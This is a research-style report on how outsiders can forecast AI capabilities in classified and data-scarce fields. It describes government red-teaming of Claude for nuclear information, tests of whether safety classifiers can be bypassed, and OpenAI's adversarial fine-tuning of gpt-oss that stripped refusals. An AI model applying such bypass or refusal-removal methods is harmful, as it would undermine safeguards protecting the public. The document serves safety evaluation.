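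Before forecasts could be scored, AISI or another evaluator would need to test several generations of models on the control part of a range, starting each model beyond the office network and publishing those results separately. The range would also need to penalize models for triggering alarms or damaging equipment. Forecasters could then predict a score for a named date, as they already do for programming. Predictions about real plants would be harder to settle because an operator may not know, or may not want to disclose, how much AI contributed to an attack.

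## What can outsiders know about AI's ability in classified fields?

AI progress in a classified field may produce no event that outsiders can see, whereas a town notices a successful attack on its water plant even if nobody says how much AI contributed. Outsiders also don't know everything the field contains, so they can't write a test that covers it. Officials with security clearances can write one, but they usually keep the results secret. If someone predicts that a model will match experienced weapons designers by 2028, the public may never learn whether the prediction was right. Cleared officials could make and score such forecasts among themselves, though there seems to be no published record of anyone doing so.

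Even a published failure would be weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish the least a model can do but not the most, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. They add that public information gives only a limited picture of what a well-resourced state could get out of a model, since states classify their own abilities. Government testers are better placed than outside ones to judge this, but the public can't see how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities.

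### Testing behind closed doors

The best-documented arrangement is between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. It began in April 2024. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment red-teaming Claude, which means trying to get harmful output from it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

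In its account, Anthropic doesn't say what the red team found. It does give detailed figures for a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear topics as concerning or harmless. Anthropic built the classifier from a list of warning signs, which the NNSA wrote at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. So even Anthropic may not know everything the testers learned about its model.

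In a preliminary test, Anthropic's classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 artificial prompts. If all the errors were missed prompts, about 73% of the test set must have been concerning (3.8% divided by 5.2%), which leaves about 80 harmless prompts. With zero false alarms in 80 prompts, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. On real conversations, the classifier raised some false alarms over discussions of events in the Middle East. Outsiders can therefore learn a fair amount about the classifier, but almost nothing about what Claude would tell someone without it.

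The lack of published red-team results shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger if the NNSA would keep its results secret whatever they were. The decision to build a classifier is slightly more informative, but a cautious agency might want one before a model knew anything dangerous.

In November 2024, the US government set up a broader arrangement, the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). It brings together the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The announcement listed the members and the fields they would examine, including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattack and conventional military capabilities. There seem to be no published scores from the taskforce's classified work.

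The body that leads the taskforce, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also has agreements with AI companies to test models before release, as does AISI in Britain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes close cooperation, with daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic gave the government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores to help them refine their attacks. But this work tested whether the safeguards could be bypassed, which doesn't show how capable the model is. Testers could get past a filter and find that the model provides little useful information, or fail to get past one on a very capable model.

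AISI publishes detailed cybersecurity results, since it can build its own simulated networks from ordinary software. It could not be as open about a nuclear test, because the questions themselves might reveal what the examiners consider important.

### Models trained on secret material

Government testers have so far mostly examined models trained on public or commercial data. The Pentagon's plan to let companies train copies of their models on classified data would make public evidence even less useful. Such a copy might share the commercial model's name and get similar scores on programming and mathematics, yet contain information that the commercial model lacks. Outsiders could not learn about this difference by testing the commercial model, however thoroughly.

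The size of the difference would depend partly on how much fine-tuning can add and partly on whether the documents contain what a user needs. Training may not be necessary, because a model on a classified network can read documents that no outside tester has. A test without those documents may understate what the model can do, as with GPT-5 and the vendor's manuals.

Company announcements don't always make clear whether an AI will work with public or classified material. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership*, about its work with the US Department of Energy, says Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research. Much of that research is public, but some of the department's work concerns nuclear weapons. The announcement doesn't specify whether Claude would see any classified material.

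Outsiders can watch contracts, budgets and official statements for signs that training on classified data has begun. These signs would help date the start of a programme, but they wouldn't show how well it worked.

### How far public knowledge has reached into secret fields

Since current results are secret, outsiders have to rely on history to judge how much protection classification gives. The cases point in different directions.

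In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from open sources. The laboratory judged their design credible, but the details remain secret, so outsiders have to take that verdict on trust. The verdict also applies only to a design on paper.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi were more sceptical of written knowledge in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. They interviewed American weapons designers and argued that the work depends on judgement acquired over years of practice alongside experienced colleagues, which documents and computer programs don't fully replace. If designers stopped practising and trained no successors, the skill could be lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie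 and Spinardi also pointed out that later national programmes generally took longer than the first, even though their scientists already knew a weapon was possible.

The two accounts are compatible if public knowledge helps people much more with designing a weapon than with making it dependable. Biology shows a similar gap between written tests and laboratory work. For AI, this suggests that classification is weakest at protecting what can be worked out from published science by reasoning alone, and that practical judgement and access to materials remain separate obstacles. But the Livermore physicists were a handful of capable people, and MacKenzie and Spinardi relied partly on designers who had reason to value their own experience. Neither case is enough to calculate how far a model would get.

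Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, needs no rare materials and little manual skill. Around 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon after. Outside researchers knew nothing of this work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the basic idea in 1976, and a year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the method now called RSA, which is essentially the one Cocks had found.

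Outsiders matched Cocks's result about four years later, but they didn't learn that they had matched it for another 20 years, because GCHQ acknowledged the work only in 1997. Anyone who predicted in 1975 when an intelligence agency would have public-key cryptography would have given too late a date, because GCHQ already had it, and could not have checked the prediction for more than two decades.

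Public-key cryptography may also make secrets look easier to rediscover than they usually are. Historians can compare secret and open discoveries only when both have become known, so the comparison excludes any result that an agency still keeps secret and nobody outside has reached.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI models have now produced results that later became secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. They don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

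The statement followed a confusing week. On Monday, 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive networks to replace older cryptography at once. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as referring to recent discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was.

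*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, confirmed the discovery on 3 December. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid and said it was separate from the attack Anthropic had published. The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves, so the confirmation may not be fully independent. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, but that adds little if both relied on the same information.

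The statements make it hard to doubt that the models helped find real weaknesses. Two competing companies reported them, and two governments treated them as genuine. The companies are also moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and they would probably not take on that expense to support an empty claim.

Much less is public about how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has identified the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Whitehouse also declined to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using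 RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected. His advice about what to replace doesn't establish that either method has failed.

Outsiders can try to infer how serious the findings are from what insiders do, but the insiders' actions conflict. The NSA and the companies are hurrying, while the British centre has kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. That decision would be strange if the findings made attacks possible today with few resources, although Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

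The companies say the discoveries came "in recent months" but are deliberately withholding the exact dates, which is the most damaging omission for forecasters. They also don't say how much the researchers contributed, how much computing the work took, or whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. A forecast that AI would find a flaw in widely used cryptography by the end of 2026 can now count as correct, but forecasts about when a model could do so without expert help, or break a particular standard, still can't be scored.

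How easily outsiders can check a cryptographic result depends on its type. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack is easy to verify if it runs within hours, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. If an attack only reduces the work needed from one impractical amount to another, verifying it may require a formal proof and experts who can confirm that the proof is about the right claim. In principle, a company could demonstrate a full attack without revealing its method by recovering test keys that outsiders had made. But this would reveal which standard was weak, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't rule out a full attack.

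The discoveries announced during 2026 also suggest that the more a result matters, the less the public learns about it:

| Announced | Finding | Known effect | What was made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and a reduced version of the AES cipher | None on systems in use | Descriptions of both attacks |
| 30 November | Theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption | Not practical, according to independent cryptographers | Papers |
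| 5 December | Weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | Severity unknown | Neither the methods nor the algorithms |

The July findings come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Three announcements are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect from responsible disclosure. If developers publish mainly harmless results, forecasts based on published results will underestimate what models can do. The underestimate could grow as models improve, because a larger share of their discoveries would be worth withholding.

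Tests of released models may not correct the error. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. An outsider who tests a later public model may get a refusal or a weak answer, even if the underlying model could have found the flaw. Outsiders cannot test the unreleased models that made the discoveries.

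If two companies separately made these discoveries within months of each other, outsiders can infer that the ability probably doesn't depend on a trick that only one of them has. Other developers, including some in countries that would not inform the US government, may gain the same ability fairly soon. That inference would be weaker if the companies had found different weaknesses or relied heavily on unusually skilled staff.

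### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A company can let outside evaluators see private evidence and publish their conclusions, rather than publishing everything or keeping it all secret. Anthropic did this when METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evidence was commercially confidential, not classified, but readers faced much the same difficulty in judging the conclusions without seeing it.

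*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week review by a small METR team. The team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. The team still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

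According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. It could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

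These rights make the assessment more useful than a conclusion alone. Readers know that the central conclusion depends heavily on material they can't see, and they know roughly what kind of material it is, but they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain, so readers might have disagreed about the conclusion even if all the evidence had been published.

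In one known case, the public and private versions of a report can be compared. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

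Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the general approach on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, objects that society can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator can't just confirm that a company has followed an accepted procedure. The evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on how they weigh the evidence, and redaction makes that weighing the hardest part to examine.

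Cotra's objection is probably weaker for a narrow factual question, such as whether a model can answer a fixed set of classified questions. Cleared experts could grade the answers and publish a score without publishing the questions, as long as the score revealed nothing important. The public currently has no such score in the nuclear case.

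## How much ability carries over from related public data?

Secrecy protects a field only if a model needs the missing material to do the work. How often models need it depends on how much ability transfers from fields with plenty of public data. If transfer is strong, a model that gets better at programming, chemistry and general reasoning will also get better at running a chemical plant, and forecasters can use trends from open fields. Otherwise, models will lag in closed fields until somebody supplies the data.

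A lag can also stay constant or grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) tested early language models on kinds of text that differed from their training data. The models did worse on this text by a roughly constant amount, but improved in line with their performance on familiar text. If forecasters knew that a closed domain behaved like this, they could take the trend for an open field and add a fixed delay. If the gap were widening, the same forecast would be too early by more each year.

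### A law fitted to English and Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models saw only Python, while others trained first on English text and then went through fine-tuning on Python. The researchers worked out how much extra Python a model without the English would have needed to predict Python equally well. When there was little Python for fine-tuning, the amount followed a simple formula:

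D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the number of extra characters of Python that the pretraining was equivalent to. D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters in the model, excluding those that represent its vocabulary and word positions. The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the results. The constant k sets the overall scale, and the exponents α and β determine how fast D_T grows with D_F and N, respectively. For transfer from English text to Python, k was about 19,000, α about 0.18 and β about 0.38.

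A model ten times as large therefore gets about 2.4 times as much from its pretraining (10^0.38), while ten times as much fine-tuning data increases that amount only about 1.5-fold (10^0.18). Matching a tenfold increase in model size takes roughly a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. If closed domains worked the same way, secrecy would protect them less every year, because developers can build larger models without obtaining secret data.

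For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on English helped as much as adding about 1,000 times that amount of Python. The formula gives a figure closer to 500 times, so it is only a rough guide even to the experiment it came from.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried pretraining on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. This raised k to about 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096, but left β unchanged. By the formula, the mix was worth about 11 times as much as English alone when there was almost no Python for fine-tuning, and about 3.5 times as much when there were a million characters of it. Related public data helped most where the target data was scarcest, as it is in a closed domain. Still, the researchers had expected code to help more, and concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on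 other languages.

They also checked whether stray Python in the English text could explain the transfer. If it did, adding about the same amount again (0.3% of the text) should have doubled the effective amount of Python. The addition raised it 4.5-fold, so most of the effect was real transfer. The result also suggests a small leak can be worth several times its own size to a model that already has related knowledge.

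Forecasters can't use these numbers for work in a laboratory or an industrial plant. The experiments covered one target language, Python, and models about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, which is itself small by current standards. They measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, not whether its programs work, and they left out reinforcement learning. Python also contains a good deal of English in its comments and names, whereas the ability to tell by feel that a cell culture is healthy has no such overlap with text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later looked at several datasets, but they were all language datasets.

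A more basic problem is that researchers can't find k and α in a closed domain. To calculate D_T, they need a comparison model trained from scratch on large amounts of the target data, which they don't have.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. That sum captured about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar across science questions, programming, mathematics and games, so it looks like a measure of general ability.

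A second, much smaller component was higher for models that were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which is why "Claudiness" is in the title.

Epoch AI has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The small difference suggests that subject matter has only a modest effect on which models do best. But a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half the variation in rankings unexplained (1 − 0.68² is about 0.54).

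These correlations also arise partly from comparing old models with new ones. Some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model outperforms a 2019 model on almost any task. Two abilities could therefore correlate strongly even if developers had improved each separately.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance everywhere, so a closed domain would follow the general trend. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. A closed domain would then follow the trend only if a developer had both a reason to work on it and the necessary data.

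Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also fits that world, although they might spend the money even if the skills transferred well. The real world is probably somewhere in between. The analysis only covers fields where people can write and publish benchmarks, and the common factor may be weaker in fields where that isn't possible.

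### Removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the open-weight model harder to misuse. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company cut this material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments but kept the model's general coding skills.

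Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after Moonshot took steps to reduce that skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without those steps and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points). But it failed twice as often as the version trained without those steps (19% against 9.5%), and a harder test might have shown a larger gap.

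This was not a clean enough experiment to conclude that five-sixths of the improvement came from transfer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company trained K3 further after pretraining. Unless Moonshot also repeated the pretraining, the new model started with whatever hacking ability K3 already had, and cutting material from later training would not have removed it. The 81% is then the score of a model with less training in hacking, rather than none.

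The comparison with K3 has a different problem. Moonshot used far more computing power for K3.1 Pro's further training, which covered hundreds of fields. K3 may have known enough about software flaws but been too poor an agent to finish a long task. In that case, general training would have helped the model use knowledge it already had, which is a narrower kind of transfer than learning a field from related ones.

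Computer security also overlaps with ordinary programming material, which is full of bugs and fixes, so a model can learn a lot about software flaws from text that nobody would label as hacking. There is no comparable public material on a plant's settings. A better experiment would train two models from the beginning on data that differed only in the removed material, as some researchers have done with smaller models. Still, Moonshot's figures show that removing the obvious data from one stage of training is far from enough to remove a skill when closely related data is public.

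### Fields that lag behind programming

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across nine benchmarks, mostly using published scores. In programming, mathematics and science, models could handle tasks of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. When models had to use web pages or operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling.

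Computer use therefore appeared to have a constant delay, at least over the period METR examined. Much of that delay may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks rather than missing knowledge. The paper that introduced OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to such clicks. That kind of problem can be fixed quickly, and the best OSWorld score roughly tripled during 2025.

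The gap widened in self-driving. The horizon of Tesla's system grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, which is a 2.3-fold increase over two years, compared with 64-fold for a field whose horizon doubles every four months. But this is weak evidence about transfer from public text, because Tesla's system is specialised and Tesla has a great deal of driving data. Driving may have improved slowly for other reasons, such as the difficulty of handling rare events. If so, plentiful data doesn't guarantee fast progress, and a forecaster shouldn't attribute every field's slow progress to missing data.

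METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it had few fields to choose from. Benchmarks are usually cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy for developers to train on. People may also tend to build them for fields where they expect progress soon. OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind with a short horizon, so METR could not tell whether fields with short horizons usually catch up.

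Even in programming, a time horizon measures work that requires little inside knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or remote contractor could do in eight hours than to what an established employee could. That difference is especially large in closed domains. A new engineer may need months to learn how a particular plant behaves, so a model with a horizon of several days in programming could still be unable to do an afternoon's work there.

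### Programming in rare languages

Researchers can test the effect of scarce data more directly by giving models familiar problems to solve in an unfamiliar programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used 80 standard problems and five languages invented largely as puzzles or jokes. In one, programs are written as theatrical dialogue, and in another they consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, has 340 to 60,000 times as many projects tagged for Python as for each of these languages.

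The best models solved every problem in Python. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the rare languages, even with full documentation in the prompt and several attempts with error messages in between. In those languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples raised the average score by less than one percentage point.

The models' mistakes depended on how rare the programming language was. In the two more common languages, they usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing or crashed. In the three rarest, between 70% and 100% of programs broke the rules of the language and never ran. This looks like very narrow transfer, since the models could clearly work out how to solve the problems and could read the rules.

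Within months, a different set-up gave almost the opposite result. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models work as agents that could edit files, run their programs and try again. The study used the same problems and four of the five languages. The table compares the average scores with scores on two well-known programming benchmarks.

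| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Four rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (very high effort) | 78.2% | 75.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 59.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had scored close to zero in most of these languages when it could only answer prompts. Access to tools alone doesn't explain the difference, because the best score in any language was 13.8% in the first tests with agents, reported on EsoLang-Bench's page.

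The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the difficult languages instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 problems to solving 29, and Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. Generating the code with Python had turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, so the agents' skill in Python carried over almost completely.

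A written description of the strategy did not help weaker agents. But with a small library of helper programs, based mostly on Opus's work, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 with the library. So once a strong model has worked out how to solve problems in an unfamiliar field, some weaker models may be able to solve them too, using tools based on its work.

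The amount of public text in a language was a poor predictor of how well the agents would do in it. Whitespace, a language written with spaces and tabs, has far fewer public projects than Brainfuck, and no model had solved any problem in it by prompting. Yet three of the six agents solved all 80 Whitespace problems, and Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of them, compared with 5% in Brainfuck. Once agents could run their code, a language's structure seems to have mattered more than its rarity.

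For developers, these results are encouraging about proprietary programming languages, but they are a poor guide to most closed domains, because the rare languages have complete public documentation and an interpreter (the program that runs the code) that shows within moments whether something works. Their inventors also made them awkward on purpose, so the low early scores reflect that difficulty as well as the scarcity of training data. Manufacturers usually want their languages to be easy to use, which may be why Llama performed so well with the robot language RAPID.

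### Inferring facts from scattered hints

Related data can also supply specific facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on data that implied a fact without stating it. In one task, the data gave distances between known cities and a city with a meaningless code name. The fine-tuned model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the same examples in a prompt did not, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. But the ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated facts.

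Later research found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots but not on their conversations. GPT-4o could then identify at least one of the chatbots from examples of its replies, so it had connected new observations with facts from earlier training. The paper also cites studies in which models described the behaviour they were being trained to show without having been given a description of it, and others in which models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable.

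Deleting every explicit statement of a fact may therefore not stop a model from learning it, if the remaining text implies it. But the experiments made inference easier by putting many consistent hints into a small dataset, whereas hints in ordinary training data are mixed with billions of unrelated sentences and some false ones. None of the experiments tested whether a model could reconstruct a real secret.

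A model also can't infer a fact that nothing public implies. A compound's boiling point follows from physics, and probably from published chemistry, but the settings used at a particular plant don't, and a larger model would be no better at guessing them. Closed domains contain both kinds of knowledge, so a model may do well on a field's general principles, and on test questions about them, while lacking the local facts that someone needs to act.

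### Recognising a field that will follow the trend

A forecaster could check whether scores in a closed domain already rise with general ability. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on and comparing the results with the common factor. A plant operator or a laboratory could write such a test from its own records and keep it private. The models should have been released within a few months of one another, because otherwise their ages alone could produce a correlation. The comparison also needs enough models, since a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level with six models, but only about 0.6 with twelve.

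The choice of open benchmark matters too. In the table of rare-language results, the six agents' scores on the rare languages have a rank correlation of 0.6 with their scores on SWE-bench Verified and 0.89 with their scores on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents working at a command line. Six agents are too few to be sure, but the best predictor for a closed domain may be an open test that requires the same way of working, even if its subject is different. On AISI's simulated plant, for example, models were first limited by how well they could break into office networks.

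If every model scores near zero, there is no correlation to calculate. For such tasks, Erdil advises looking at the available data and reward signals instead. The rare languages suggest that quick, reliable feedback can make up for having very little data, provided the rules are available. If so, programming a controller that has a good simulator should follow the general trend sooner than growing cells. Tasks that depend on arbitrary local facts should follow it only when the user can supply those facts.

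If ability in a field depends on whether developers train for it, forecasters should also watch what developers buy. Industrial companies pay for help with their equipment, so developers have a commercial reason to collect data and build training environments for industrial work. Few customers want help with weapons design, and most of those are governments. Forecasters might learn from contracts and job advertisements that a developer has started on a field before any benchmark shows progress, but not how well the training worked.

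A wide spread of scores among similar models can be an early sign of a rapid rise. On the steep part of an S-shaped curve, like those Epoch AI fits to each benchmark, a small improvement in general ability raises the score a lot. The six agents in the table were within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores in the rare languages spanned 88 points. If a closed domain had a similar spread, a forecaster who tested only Kimi K2.5 would find almost no ability, even though another model with about the same score on an ordinary programming test could already do nearly all the tasks.

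## How much can fine-tuning on a little data add?

A test of a released model shows what that model can do on the day of the test. If the weights are public, anyone with a specialist dataset can train the model further for a small fraction of the original cost, so a forecast based on the test may be out of date before the next model comes out. In a closed domain, scores might stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise steeply because somebody trained a model on the right data.

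### New knowledge and hidden ability

Further training can raise a score by adding knowledge the model lacked, by bringing out ability it already had but used badly, or by stopping it from refusing. Removing refusals does not change what the model can do, so it has no bearing on a forecast of capability.

An evaluator can uncover hidden ability before release by fine-tuning the model and testing it again. Knowledge the model lacks is harder to account for, because the evaluator may not have the data that a later user will have. The amount of training needed gives a rough clue to whether a gain came from hidden ability or new knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually makes only shallow changes and leaves a model's underlying abilities intact. If so, hidden ability should come back after a little training,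 while a model would need much more to learn a field it has never seen.

Fine-tuning often teaches a model something new while also building on its earlier training. The small model that Kersting and colleagues fine-tuned on Mitsubishi's controller dialect must have learned some of the dialect's rules, but it probably also drew on its earlier training in similar languages. Its programs often compiled but didn't make sense, so it seems to have learned the language better than the engineering behind the programs.

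### Cheap improvements in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including fine-tuning, access to tools and better prompts. The improvements applied to different tasks, so the researchers expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

The gain from an improvement is how many times more computing power it would have taken to train a model that did equally well without it. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On tests of facts and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train.

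A forecaster can convert these gains into time. If developers quadruple the computing power they use for training every year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. A forecast that ignored these gains could predict a capability's arrival that many months too late.

The gains were often narrow, however. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on instruction-following tests by more than a 3,900-fold increase in computing power would have, but it did not improve scores on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they did not know how far the gains would add up or whether they would hold for larger models. Most of their examples helped a model use what it already knew or look things up, and few resemble teaching it a field that is missing from public text.

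Since 2023, developers have taken over much of this work. They now usually train a model to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools before releasing it, so outsiders have fewer easy ways to improve it. The 2023 figures therefore probably overstate how much someone could improve a current model with the same techniques.

Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by putting protections in place at a level of capability below the one they consider dangerous. The right size for the buffer depends on how much later training can add, and few public studies have measured that for dangerous capabilities.

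### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an expert could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, who could not build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, then compared both with o3, a leading closed model OpenAI had released that spring.

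The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. Its scores rose considerably during training, mostly because it stopped refusing and used a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training in that skill.

The cybersecurity version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level competition problems was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools or gave up too early on approaches that were working. These weaknesses had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, and more practice on security problems did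 not fix them.

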